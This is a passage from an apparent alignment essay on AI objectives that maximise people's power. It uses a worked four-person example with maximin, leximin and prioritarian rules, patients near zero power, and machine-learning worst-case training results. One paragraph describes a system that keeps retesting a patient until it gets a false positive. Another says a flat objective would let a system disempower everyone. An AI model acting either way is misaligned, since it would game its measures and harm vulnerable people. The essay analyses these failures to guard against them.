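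But he was never in the floor group, because he could still control things with his eyes. The evidence is weaker for people who can no longer move even their eyes. Only one of du Bois and colleagues' 42 patients was in that condition.

A system that classified locked-in people by what was possible in 2023 would now be wrong about many of them, because the technology has continued to advance. In September 2026, Paradromics (2026) announced that the first user of its fully implanted device had answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. In November, The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) described a man whose implant turns brain signals directly into intelligible speech, and a trained singer who could sing a scale again. Later that month, the US regulator approved a "pivotal" trial of Neuralink's implant in people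 with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*).

A device may also work for only part of the day. Locked-in people need to be able to call a carer at night, but sleep changes activity in the part of the brain that most implants read. Someone with many bits of power in the afternoon may have none at three in the morning. Power should therefore not be measured only when a technician is there.

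### Dying people

The ICECAP Supportive Care Measure is a questionnaire for people near the end of life. They report how often they can make the decisions they need to make about their life and care, choosing one of four answers from "most of the time" to "never". The questionnaire therefore treats having a say as something that can vary until late in an illness. Only people who would answer "never", and whom nobody could help to decide more often, belong in the floor group.

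The questionnaire covers six other things, including love and affection, dignity, physical suffering and whether people have been able to make the preparations they want. A power objective leaves most of these out, but it does count preparation. Suppose a woman decides on Monday that she wants to be at home on Friday, when she expects to be unconscious. If her family and doctors will follow her decision, she has power on Monday over what happens on Friday, and the goal-attainment measure counts this with a small discount for the delay. If they are likely to ignore her, her score on Monday is lower, even though her physical condition is the same.

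An AI system can therefore raise some dying people's power by asking early what they want and making sure others carry it out. Once the woman is unconscious, her momentary power is 0 bits, and respecting her decision no longer increases it. A system that considers only momentary power would have no reason on Friday to keep the promise made to her on Monday.

### How many people are near zero at any time

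The United Nations estimates that roughly 130 million people are born worldwide each year and a little over 60 million die, which is about 360,000 births and 170,000 deaths a day. At these average rates, a city of a million people has around 40 births and 20 deaths a day, and a town of a thousand has about 16 babies under the age of one.

An objective that takes the lowest momentary power in a population will be close to zero almost all the time, even in a small town. Switching to lifetime power removes most babies from the group near zero but leaves some of the dying and the long-term unresponsive. The long-term unresponsive are a small share of the population. Du Bois and colleagues cite estimates of 4,000 to 16,000 people in the UK with a diagnosis of unresponsive wakefulness, and up to three times as many who are minimally conscious. But the size of the group doesn't affect maximin, because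 one person at zero is enough to make the minimum zero.

### Two ways to be wrong about a patient

A system can give up on someone who could have had more power, or it can pursue a gain that does not exist. A single test can easily lead to either error. As a rough calculation, suppose that 25 of 100 patients who show no response at the bedside can follow commands. Suppose also that the test detects 38% of those 25, the rate that Bodien and colleagues found in people who visibly follow commands, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 75. It would then correctly flag about ten patients, miss about 15 and wrongly flag about four.

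A patient who fails this test still has an 18% chance of being able to follow commands, compared with 25% before it. That is far too high to rule out the ability. If the test instead wrongly passes 23% of patients who cannot follow commands, like the worst method Gorenshtein and colleagues examined, a patient who passes has only a 36% chance of being able to follow them.

Repeating a test makes at least one false positive more likely. With one of the lenient methods, the share of patients who had at least one positive result rose from 14% after one run to 63% after seven, although none of them had received a command. An AI system that scores better whenever the least powerful person appears to gain power has a reason to keep testing until it gets a positive result. The designer should set the number of attempts in advance, and someone other than the system should judge the results.

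Wrongly judging someone to be beyond help can lead to their death, since doctors and families consider awareness when deciding whether to withdraw life support. The mistake also tends to go uncorrected, because nobody offers a communication device to a patient they believe is unaware, so the patient has no chance to prove them wrong. In a French survey of 44 locked-in people, which du Bois and colleagues cite, the correct diagnosis took 78 days on average and more than four years in some cases.

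Trying to raise a person's power when it cannot be raised wastes time and money that could have helped someone else. It can also credit a patient with a choice they never made, for instance if a device interprets random brain activity as a refusal of pain relief. Carers can catch this mistake by asking questions whose answers they already know, and by running the whole procedure on recordings made without any command.

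Because the two errors differ, a system can arrange inexpensive checks at fixed intervals for everyone whose condition is unclear, but it should require much stronger evidence before it changes someone's treatment or diverts large resources to them on the basis of an apparent answer. For each patient, it should record a probability and the date of the next check rather than a permanent label, which would stay the same when the patient's condition or the available equipment changed.

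## Testing whether the objective still guides choice: maximin, leximin and the next worst-off

Suppose the designer has chosen a measure that gives Ana 0 bits whatever the system does. Tiny Gain drops out of the example, leaving four options. Maximin scores each option by the power of the least powerful person, who is Ana in all four.

| Option | Power in bits, lowest first | Maximin score | Leximin rank |
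|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0, 1, 6, 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Help Ben | 0, 3, 6, 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Help Dan | 0, 1, 6, 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Strip Everyone | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 |

Maximin therefore ranks helping Ben and ignoring him equally, and it gives the system no reason to leave Ben, Cleo and Dan any choices.

Philosophers define maximin in two slightly different ways. Barrett (2018), in *Is Maximin egalitarian?*, uses a version that ranks two outcomes only when their worst-off people are at different levels. Barrett notes that other writers add that outcomes with equal worst-off levels are equally just. Maximin therefore either doesn't rank Keep and Strip Everyone or ranks them as equally good. An AI system still has to act under either definition, so its choice depends on whatever breaks the tie.

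Something the designer never thought about could easily break the tie. Many programs that look for the highest score return whichever tied option is listed first. Heitzig and Potham have their system choose at random, with better-scoring actions more likely. Combined with maximin, that rule would give each of the four options a probability of 1/4, and a system that faced the same choice ten times would have a 94% chance of picking Strip Everyone at least once. A small penalty for using electricity would also break the tie, in favour of whichever option used the least.

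### When the objective is flat

A maximin objective is flat when the lowest level of power is the same under every available action. This happens whenever the same person is at the bottom whichever action the system takes and no action changes that person's level.

The first condition matters because a person stuck at a higher level gives everyone else some protection. If Ana had 0.5 bits whatever happened, Strip Everyone would put the other three below her and score 0, while the other options would score 0.5. Maximin would then reject Strip Everyone, though it would still permit cutting Ben, Cleo and Dan to 0.5 bits each. When the stuck person is at 0, the bottom of the scale, nobody can fall below them, so this protection disappears. If the second condition fails because some action can raise the person slightly, the objective is no longer flat, but options like Tiny Gain then score highest.

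An objective can also be flat when the system could help any one of the people at the bottom. Suppose two patients are unresponsive and a single communication device would work for either. Whoever gets it, the other stays at 0, so maximin gives the same score to both choices and to leaving the device unused. Neither patient belongs to the floor group, because for each of them some action would raise their power. A designer who checks people one at a time will miss this problem, which can be found by checking whether any single plan would lift everybody above 0 at once. No plan would do that in a city with 40 births a day if the objective measures momentary power.

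If the system is unsure about a patient's condition, the objective can still distinguish between some options. Suppose there is an 18% chance that Ana has 4 bits, which she would lose only under Strip Everyone, and that the system maximises the expected value of the lowest level. Help Ben then scores 0.54, Keep and Help Dan score 0.18, and Strip Everyone scores 0. But with 20 such patients whose conditions are independent, the chance that none of them is at zero is about one in a thousand trillion. The scores shrink accordingly, to far below any realistic error in the system's estimates.

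### Leximin, step by step

Leximin compares two options by listing everyone's power from lowest to highest under each, then choosing the option with the higher level at the first position where the lists differ.

Help Ben and Help Dan both leave Ana at 0, so the next comparison decides between them. Help Ben wins it, 3 to 1, and Dan's 4 extra bits don't affect the result. Help Dan and Keep tie at 0, 1 and 6, and Help Dan wins the last comparison, 14 to 10. Keep beats Strip Everyone at the second comparison, 1 to 0. The full ranking, from best to worst, is Help Ben, Help Dan, Keep, Strip Everyone.

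Leximin handles a larger floor group in the same way. In a town with 16 babies at 0 bits under every option, the first 16 comparisons tie and the choice depends on the seventeenth person. The comparison requires both lists to cover the same people, including anyone who dies under one of the options.

Leximin also compares levels by their position in the sorted list, regardless of who holds them. An option that swapped Ben's and Cleo's levels would tie with Keep, because the sorted list would still be 0, 1, 6, 10. Someone who thinks Cleo has a claim to keep the power she already has will need a rule besides leximin.

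A more serious weakness is that levels cancel only if they are exactly equal, and a system that estimates power from data will almost never produce exact ties. Suppose its estimates of Ana's power are off by a few thousandths of a bit, independently for each option and equally likely to be too high or too low, while its other figures are exact. Keep, Help Ben and Help Dan then each have about a 31% chance of being chosen. Strip Everyone has about an 8% chance, because it can be chosen only if the estimates of Ana's power under the other three options all fall below zero. An error in the third decimal place could therefore leave all four people without any choices. Rounding every estimate to the nearest tenth of a bit would restore the tie in most cases, but the designer would then also be choosing which real improvements to ignore.

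### Separability

Separability requires that people whose level is the same in two outcomes make no difference to how those outcomes are ranked. We can test a rule by changing the unaffected person's level while keeping the options the same for everyone else. Ana's power is the same under Keep and Help Ben, so we can change it from 0 bits to 5 in both.

| Ana's level | Keep (Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan) | Help Ben (Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan) | Maximin | Leximin |
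|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0, 1, 6, 10 | 0, 3, 6, 10 | Tie | Help Ben |
| 5 bits | 5, 1, 6, 10 | 5, 3, 6, 10 | Help Ben | Help Ben |

Maximin violates separability, because whether it favours helping Ben depends on Ana, whom the choice does not affect. Leximin always satisfies it. Leximin compares two outcomes at the lowest level where they have different numbers of people, and prefers the outcome with fewer people there. An unaffected person adds one to the count at the same level in both outcomes, so that person's level does not affect the comparison.

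The economists d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, used this requirement to show what singles leximin out. They imagine a planner who ranks outcomes using only people's levels of welfare, and they impose six conditions:

1. The ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's levels in those two.
2. An outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall.
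3. People's names do not matter.
4. The planner can tell who is better off than whom but cannot compare the sizes of gains.
5. The ranking is separable.
6. The rule is not "leximax", the mirror image of leximin, which puts the best-off first.

Leximin is the only rule that meets all six conditions. The proof begins with a conflict between two people, one of whom is worse off than the other in both outcomes, while nobody else is affected. Separability lets the planner ignore the unaffected people. The first five conditions then require the planner either to favor the worse-off person in every such conflict or to favor the better-off person in every one. Favoring the worse-off person leads to leximin, while favoring the better-off person leads to leximax, which the sixth condition excludes. Maximin fails the fifth condition. It also fails the second, because it ties Help Dan with Keep even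 though Dan gains and nobody loses.

The fourth condition is the hardest to accept for someone who measures power in bits, because bits express the sizes of gains. d'Aspremont and Gevers thought that a planner who can compare people at all would naturally compare both levels and gains. They also show that if the planner can compare gains but not levels, the first three conditions leave only utilitarianism, which adds everything up. Utilitarianism is separable too, and in the example it ranks Help Dan first with 21 bits in total, then Help Ben with 19, Keep with 17 and Strip Everyone with 0. Separability therefore removes the flatness without settling how much priority Ben should have over Dan. The best reason to accept the fourth condition is that a designer may trust a measure to show who has more power, but not how much more. That designer can still use leximin, whose ranking is the same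 in bits as in numbers of outcomes.

Some philosophers reject separability. Barrett reports that John Broome and Peter Vallentyne use it to distinguish prioritarians, who accept it, from egalitarians, who reject it. Prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, while egalitarians care how people stand relative to one another. Bertil Tungodden has argued that egalitarians need not reject separability. The example gives egalitarians some support, because raising Ben from 1 bit to 3 narrows the gap between him and Ana when she has 5 bits but widens it when she has 0. This does not defend maximin, however, which takes no account of gaps. Barrett argues that every existing proof of maximin from a concern for equality and efficiency fails, because its assumptions are inconsistent with a formal property that any reasonable conception of equality must have.

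Heitzig and Potham's axioms for combining different people's power include separability, which they call "independence". They also require the total to be continuous and to rise whenever anyone's power rises. Leximin counts every gain, but it is not continuous, since the smallest loss to Ana would outweigh any gain to the others. Because they require continuity, they use a soft aggregate instead.

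### A least advantaged group instead of one person

Rawls's own version applies to a least advantaged group, so Ben's gains can count alongside Ana's and the objective's value can still differ between options. Whether it gives sensible results depends on how the designer defines the group, a question that Tungodden and Vallentyne examine.

The obvious version, which maximises the average power of everyone with less than half the median, penalises the system for helping Ben. Under Keep, the median is 3.5 bits, so Ana and Ben are both in the group and their average is 0.5. Under Help Ben, the median is 4.5, and Ben's 3 bits put him above the cutoff of 2.25. Ana is then alone in the group, so its average falls to 0. Under Strip Everyone, nobody is below half the median, so there is no group to average.

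Tungodden and Vallentyne avoid this by looking at everyone who is in the group under either of the two options. One option is better than the other if at least one of these people gains from it and none loses. By that test, Help Ben beats Keep, and Keep beats Strip Everyone. The test does not rank Help Dan against Keep, because helping Dan affects nobody in the group.

They also discuss a rule that ranks every pair of options. It adds up each person's benefits, counting them only up to a cutoff, and breaks ties by the total without the cutoff. With the cutoff at 4 bits, Help Ben scores 11, Keep scores 0 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, Help Dan also scores 9, and Strip Everyone scores 0. Help Dan ranks ahead of Keep because its total without the cutoff is higher, so the ranking matches leximin's.

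Where the cutoff is set matters a great deal when someone is at zero. With a cutoff of 0.5 bits, the first three options all score 1.5, and the tie-break puts Help Dan ahead of Help Ben. Tungodden and Vallentyne consider cutoffs set a fixed amount above the worst-off person's level or at a percentage of it, and either works for their purposes. But when that level is 0, a cutoff at 150% of it is also 0, so nobody is in the group, every option scores 0, and the tie-break alone decides. This turns a rule meant to favour the least advantaged into plain addition. A designer who uses this approach should set the cutoff a fixed number of bits above the worst-off person's level, and high enough to include people the system can help.

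### Worst cases in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have met the same problem when training systems to do well in the worst case. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which one program, the adversary, laid out simulated mazes and another, the agent, learned to find a goal in them. When the researchers rewarded the adversary for keeping the agent's score low, it built mazes with unreachable goals. Every strategy fails equally in such a maze, so the agent has nothing to learn.

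They then added a second agent and rewarded the adversary for the difference between the two agents' scores. The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. Agents trained this way solved a new maze called Labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents given worst-case training, and solved a harder maze in 18% of trials, compared with none. In another experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged robot. Once the worst-case adversary reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

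In the mazes, the worst case could not be improved at all. A worst case that can be improved slightly causes a different problem. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small worked example, in which a program must predict two sources of data with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6. One source always produces 0.1. The other is a fair coin that produces 0 or 1, so no prediction can bring its average squared error below 0.25.

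| Prediction | Error on the constant source | Error on the coin | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Worst-case training picks 0.6. Compared with 0.3, that reduces the error on the coin by 0.03 and increases the error on the predictable source by 0.21. The coin's error determines the choice even though nearly all of it is unavoidable. Agarwal and Zhang propose comparing the program's error on each source with the lowest error it could achieve there, which favours 0.3, though they also construct a case where worst-case training arguably does better.

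Subtracting the best achievable score, as both of these remedies do in some form, does not help when the agent lacks the information needed to reach it. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) studied mazes in which the agent must turn left or right without knowing where the goal is. It earns 1 for guessing correctly and −1 for guessing wrongly, so even the best strategy earns 1.0 less, on average, than an agent that knew the answer would. In ordinary mazes, this shortfall is never more than 0.9. An adversary that looks for the largest shortfall therefore keeps choosing the guessing mazes, and the agent stops improving at the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues note that many strategies tie on the worst case, and that chance and the starting point usually determine which one the agent learns.

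The proposed remedy, an algorithm called ReMiDi, resembles leximin. Once training on the worst mazes is finished, ReMiDi holds the agent's behaviour there constant, sets those mazes aside and looks for the worst case among the rest. It was tested on a game with 64 levers, only one of which was correct. When the agent could not see which lever was correct, both the old method and ReMiDi succeeded about one time in 64, the best possible rate. When the agent could see the answer, ReMiDi was always right, while the old method still did no better than guessing. With simulated walking robots, average reward on ordinary walking rose from −50 to 257 for a four-legged "ant" and from 126 to 344 for a two-legged walker.

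Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to expose the problem, and they say it had not mattered much in many earlier benchmarks. In one of their experiments, an agent that trained almost entirely blindfolded still learned to solve many ordinary mazes. ReMiDi also does not fully implement leximin, because it sets aside any maze that the agent cannot tell apart from the worst ones. Beukman and colleagues leave a complete version to future work.

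Later researchers have mostly tried to direct training towards tasks where improvement is possible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates the expected shortfall that a better strategy could remove from the shortfall that no strategy could. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, build on a score called learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. Impossible tasks and tasks the agent has mastered both score 0, while a task it solves half the time scores the maximum, 0.25. Their method extends this score to tasks without a simple pass or fail, and it beat earlier methods in two of three test environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses learnability to choose training tasks.

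Language models also encounter impossible tasks in training. In GRPO, a common training method, a model attempts each problem several times and learns from the differences between its better and worse attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports that a small model failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition mathematics problems. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such problems the "dead zone", where more attempts make no difference if the true success rate is zero. These problems, about 7% of the total, waste computing time, but the model still learns from the other 93% because GRPO adds up what it learns from all the problems. Under a worst-case objective, a single impossible problem would stop the model from learning.

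In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, a substantial fraction of these problems became learnable when the model received a different kind of help, the beginning of a correct solution. Similarly, a new communication device can take a patient out of the floor group.

The closest parallel to a population of people comes from medicine. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict illness in groups of patients who had taken different tests. A model can predict poorly for one group because its tests carry little information, and worst-case training concentrates on that group without benefit. Konti and colleagues instead estimated the best result achievable for each group and trained on the shortfall from it. In one comparison, they used a US health survey and gave three groups entirely different sets of test results.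 The worst-off group's prediction error was 0.590, compared with 0.622 for a recent method based on worst-case training. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the shortfall measure may not account for the whole improvement.

The approach did worse than the competing methods when Konti and colleagues gave four heart hospitals non-overlapping sets of tests. They think a likely reason is that they could not reliably estimate the best achievable result for the smallest hospitals. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, a safety margin lowered the estimated best error from 0.237 to 0.027, making the room for improvement look far larger than the data suggested. An AI system that overestimated how much power Ana could have would similarly keep directing effort to her that could have helped Ben.

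### From training tasks to people

A minimum that no action can change gives no guidance, whether it is a score in a maze or a person's power in bits. The experiments show that this happens in working systems, and that setting the worst case aside and moving to the next worst can restore learning. But none of them measured human power, and most used small simulations in which the researchers knew which tasks were impossible, whereas a hospital cannot be certain which patients' power cannot be raised.

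The problem is likely to be worse for people in one respect, because a large population already contains some whose power is near zero, whereas an adversary had to find or build the impossible mazes. An agent that trains on impossible mazes fails to learn, but a capable system with a flat objective could still act, and its objective would not penalize disempowering everyone.

Researchers can drop an impossible maze from training without harming anyone, but dropping Ana from the objective would remove the system's only reason to protect any power she might later turn out to have. Leximin keeps her in the objective and always compares her level of power first. But as long as that level stays the same, leximin gives the system no reason to do anything else for her.

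## When the worst-off can be helped only slightly and at great cost

With Tiny Gain back among the options, the maximin objective is no longer flat.

| Option | Power in bits, lowest first | Maximin score | Leximin rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0, 1, 6, 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Help Ben | 0, 3, 6, 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Help Dan | 0, 1, 6, 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Strip Everyone | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Tiny Gain | 0.01, 1, 3, 7 | 0.01 | 1 |

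Maximin and leximin now both rank Tiny Gain first, because its lowest level is 0.01 and every other option's is 0. The 3 bits that Cleo loses, the 3 that Dan loses and the 2 that Ben could have gained do not affect either ranking.

The losses could be much larger without changing the result. If the equipment for Ana cost so much that all four people ended up with 0.01 bits each, both rules would still rank that outcome above Help Ben. A designer who adopted leximin to rule out Strip Everyone could therefore get almost the same outcome anyway.

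### An error of a hundredth of a bit

Only exact ties cancel under leximin, so a mistake about Ana's power affects the ranking in the same way as a real change. Suppose the equipment in Tiny Gain does nothing for her. The true list for that option is then 0, 1, 3, 7, which leximin ranks fourth, below Keep. Overestimating her power by 0.01 bits moves the option to first place. Because Ana's true power in this example is 0 under every option, even smaller errors can reverse the whole ranking.

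| Option | True rank | Estimate of Ana's power | Rank using the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Ben | 1 | −0.008 | 5 |
| Help Dan | 2 | −0.006 | 4 |
| Keep | 3 | −0.004 | 3 |
| Tiny Gain | 4 | −0.002 | 2 |
| Strip Everyone | 5 | 0 | 1 |

If the system's estimates can't fall below zero, Strip Everyone still ranks last, but upward errors of the same size can still reverse the order of the other four.

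A hundredth of a bit is also very hard to measure. It is roughly the channel capacity of a lamp that responds correctly to 56% of Ana's twitches. A researcher would need to record about 540 twitches to tell that lamp from one that switches at random, assuming a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With only 100 twitches, a random lamp would match exactly half of them 8% of the time. In the other 92% of cases, the capacity calculated directly from the share of matches would be above zero. Unless the designer tells the system to ignore differences that small, leximin would rank a useless lamp with such a result above anything the system could do for Ben.

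### Arrow's and Harsanyi's cases

Economists objected to maximin on these grounds soon after *A Theory of Justice* appeared. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, Arrow (1973) was sympathetic to much of the book but pointed out that under maximin, any benefit to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to someone better off, provided the loss does not leave them below the worst-off person's level. In his example, maximin would apparently require a society to adopt medical procedures that keep people "barely alive but with little satisfaction", even if the procedures cost so much that the rest of the population falls into poverty.

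Whether a power objective would do the same depends on the measure. A person whom doctors keep alive but who has no control over anything has 0 bits of momentary power, so prolonging that life adds nothing to the measure. If the goal-attainment measure is defined so that every extra step of life raises the score, Arrow's case would arise as he described it.

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975) gives three more cases. Some of Harsanyi's language is dated, including a once-common term for intellectual disability that is now offensive.

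In the first example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients who are critically ill with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live several months longer with the drug. Harsanyi argued that the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, whereas by common sense it should go to the patient who would recover.

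Harsanyi's conclusion follows only if the cancer patient is worse off whoever gets the drug, for instance because we compare whole lives and this patient's life has been much shorter or harder. Suppose instead that we rank outcomes by the power people have afterwards. The untreated patient dies and counts as 0 bits, while the treated patient has 10 bits if otherwise healthy and 3 if terminally ill. Treating the otherwise healthy patient then gives (0, 10), and treating the cancer patient gives (0, 3). Maximin ranks these outcomes equally, and leximin favors treating the patient who would recover.

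His second case has the same structure as Tiny Gain. A society has met the material needs of its two members and has resources left over, which it cannot divide. It can teach higher mathematics to one member, who has exceptional ability and a passion for the subject, or give remedial training to the other, who has a severe intellectual disability and might learn to tie their shoelaces and get minor satisfaction from it. The second member is worse off either way, so maximin requires the training. Harsanyi thought the mathematics would do much more good.

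However, he was comparing satisfaction, and the comparison could come out differently in bits. Every doubling of a person's outcomes counts as 1 bit, so an improvement that looks trivial to an observer may be as large in bits as the one given up for it. A designer should check the size in bits before treating the gain in any real case as tiny.

In Harsanyi's third case, a very expensive treatment would improve the disabled person's condition very slightly, and the society could pay for it only by denying higher education to some of its most brilliant members. Maximin requires the treatment however many people lose their education and however much they want it. This version stipulates that the gain is very small and sets no limit on the losses, so it doesn't depend on how we compare learning to tie shoelaces with learning mathematics.

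### Rawls's reply about linked expectations

Rawls had considered this kind of objection and answered it with his assumption that people's prospects are close-knit, so that such cases would not arise in practice. Better prospects for the more advantaged pay for their training and encourage them to perform better, and everyone else benefits from the results. He also thought that an improvement at the bottom would usually help the people in between, because laws and courts serve interests that everyone shares. (He set severe disability aside when he developed the theory, so Harsanyi's examples also involve people whose claims he had postponed.)

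Arrow thought the claim about linked expectations was plainly false. A government that cuts both welfare payments and income tax for the rich makes the rich better off and the poor worse off. Even with perfect equality of opportunity, differences in luck and inherited family advantages would still make people unequal, and their interests would then sometimes conflict.

He added that if the reply were true, Rawls's contrast with utilitarianism would make no practical difference. If everyone's satisfaction rises and falls together, maximising the minimum and maximising the total lead to the same policies. Rawls partly accepted this, writing that where benefits spread widely, the difference principle has "somewhat similar practical consequences" to maximising the average.

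The reply is partly right even for people with very little power. People who design communication devices need education, money and freedom to experiment, so a system that took these from Cleo and Dan might reduce what anyone could do for Ana in ten years. A system that looked far enough ahead would count that against Tiny Gain. But the case against Tiny Gain then depends entirely on Ana's future. If Cleo and Dan were musicians whose work would never affect her, maximin would give the system no reason to spare them.

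Rawls offered a different defence in 1974, which Harsanyi quotes in a postscript. Rawls wrote that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of a society and not for a doctor choosing between patients. Harsanyi replied that his examples do not depend on scale. A country has to decide whether its health service should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that decision affects several hundred thousand people. He also asked at what number of people one moral principle is supposed to replace another.

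A designer can't rely on the distinction in any case, because an AI system that follows a single objective may both help to set a city's health budget and assign hospital beds. If maximin suits only the budget, someone has to write a different rule for assigning beds.

### The case for helping people who are harder to help

These objections leave open the possibility that small gains to badly off people should sometimes come before larger gains to others. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a parent with two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, assigns numbers to how well off the children would be.

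| Move | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|
| To the city | 20 | 10 |
| To the suburb | 25 | 9 |

The suburb gives the first child 5 more units, while the city gives the second child only 1 more. Nagel still thought it more urgent to help the second child. Many parents would probably agree, although the suburb has the higher total, 34 to 30. A utilitarian also gives badly off people priority when they are easier to help, as they often are, but Nagel claimed that they have some priority even when they are harder to help.

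But Nagel did not make this priority absolute. He wrote that the urgency is "not necessarily decisive", and that an improvement for the second child matters more than "an equal or somewhat greater" one for the first. In Parfit's numbers, the first child's possible gain is five times the second's, while in Tiny Gain, Cleo and Dan lose 600 times as much as Ana gains. Someone can consistently choose the city and reject Tiny Gain, whereas maximin would require choosing the city even if the suburb raised the first child to a million. The two ratios use different units, though. Parfit stipulates that each of his units is a roughly equal benefit whoever receives it, and nobody has shown this for bits.

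Parfit calls the prioritarian position the Priority View and, like Nagel, does not make the priority absolute. Someone who believes that inequality is bad in itself must say that Strip Everyone is better than Keep in one respect, because it leaves all four people equal, even if it is much worse overall. On the Priority View, Strip Everyone is not better in any respect. Parfit compares badly off people to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe because of how high they are and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

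Harsanyi attributes a stronger argument to Rawls, based on Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. If a society denies resources to a badly off person because others would benefit more, it might seem to be using that person for the others' sake. Harsanyi answers that using people means making their bodies, abilities or perhaps property serve others, and that nobody does this by giving a scarce resource to someone who needs it more. If that did count as using people, then sacrificing one person's vital need for another's minor one would be worse.

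### Can priority be strong without being absolute?

An objective that gives worse-off people extra but finite weight rejects Tiny Gain if the weights are moderate, but it can also favor taking away a worse-off person's only bit to give many better-off people tiny gains. Suppose a bit for Ben counts 1,000 times as much as a bit for someone who already has 10. Taking away Ben's only bit would count as an improvement if more than a million such people each gained a thousandth of a bit. A system with hundreds of millions of users could easily face that choice.

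The philosopher T. M. Scanlon had a similar case in mind when he asked whether we should spare one person an hour of extremely painful electric shocks if several million people would each miss 15 minutes of World Cup coverage. He thought that we should. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, investigate whether any rule can respect this judgement without giving the worst-off absolute priority. They consider four conditions, which in simplified form are:

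1. **Strong priority.** For any gain to a very badly off person, there is some loss so small that imposing it on each of the best-off people is worthwhile, however many of them there are.
2. **Some adding up.** In a large enough population, a small enough loss to one person is worthwhile if everyone else gains enough.
3. **No circles.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then C is not better than A, and the same holds for longer chains.
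4. **Replication.** Copying everyone in both outcomes the same number of times does not change which outcome is better.

No ranking meets all four. Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate the proof with 500 people, of whom 100 have 0 units of benefit and 400 have 200. Suppose it is an improvement to give 3 units to one badly off person even if every well-off person loses 1 unit. Repeating this for each of the 100 badly off people improves the outcome at every step, and at the end 100 people have 3 units and 400 have 100. Because the ranking cannot be circular, the starting point cannot be better than this result.

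Take a population of five and assume that a loss of 3 units to one person is worthwhile if the other four each gain 100. Then one person at 0 and four at 200 is better than one person at 3 and four at 100. Copying these two outcomes 100 times gives the start and end of the longer story, respectively, so the start must be better than the end, which contradicts the earlier conclusion.

Over the 100 steps, the well-off lose 40,000 units and the badly off gain 300. An AI system that judged each step separately could approve all of them and reach an outcome that its designer would have rejected as a single proposal.

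Fleurbaey and Tungodden had already proved a related result in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010). Anyone who accepts replication, and denies that very small gains to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off, has to accept maximin, and therefore that a tiny gain to the worst-off person justifies substantial losses for any number of well-off people. In the questionnaires reported in *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics* (Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010), a majority of participants rejected both kinds of trade-off.

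### What a designer would have to give up

Fleurbaey and colleagues describe, without endorsing, several rules that avoid the contradiction by dropping or weakening one of the conditions. All of these rules reject Tiny Gain in some version of the four-person example, but each has a drawback that matters for a power objective.

A rule called geometric Gini does not satisfy replication. It gives the best-off person's level a weight of 1 and doubles the weight for each next-worse-off person, so Ana's weight is 8. The scores are 34 for Help Ben, 30 for Help Dan, 26 for Keep, about 17 for Tiny Gain and 0 for Strip Everyone. This ranking seems sensible, but it depends on how many other people there are. Adding seven people with 1 bit each, whom the choice did not affect, would raise Ana's weight to 1,024. Her gain of a hundredth of a bit would then outweigh the losses to Cleo and Dan, and Tiny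 Gain would rank above Keep. The rule therefore violates separability, and in a city it would come very close to absolute priority.

A poverty-line rule limits the adding up by totaling only how far people fall below a fixed line, with extra weight for those furthest below it. The levels of people above the line are used only to break ties. The calculations here set the weights by taking the square root of each person's power, as Fleurbaey and colleagues also do in their illustrations. With the line at 4 bits, the rule ranks Keep above Tiny Gain, because Tiny Gain pushes Cleo below the line. With the line at 3 bits, it ranks Tiny Gain higher, because Cleo and Dan stay at or above the line and their losses don't add to the total. Fleurbaey and colleagues acknowledge that, under this rule, a very small benefit to one person just below the line could justify bringing everyone else down to it.

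Nagel and Scanlon proposed another approach, based on the strength of each person's complaint. In one version, a person's complaint about an option is the difference between what they get and the most they could have got under any available option, again using square roots. The rule is to choose the option that makes the largest complaint as small as possible.

| Option | Largest complaint | Whose |
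|---|---|---|
| Help Ben | 0.58 | Dan |
| Keep | 0.73 | Ben |
| Help Dan | 0.73 | Ben |
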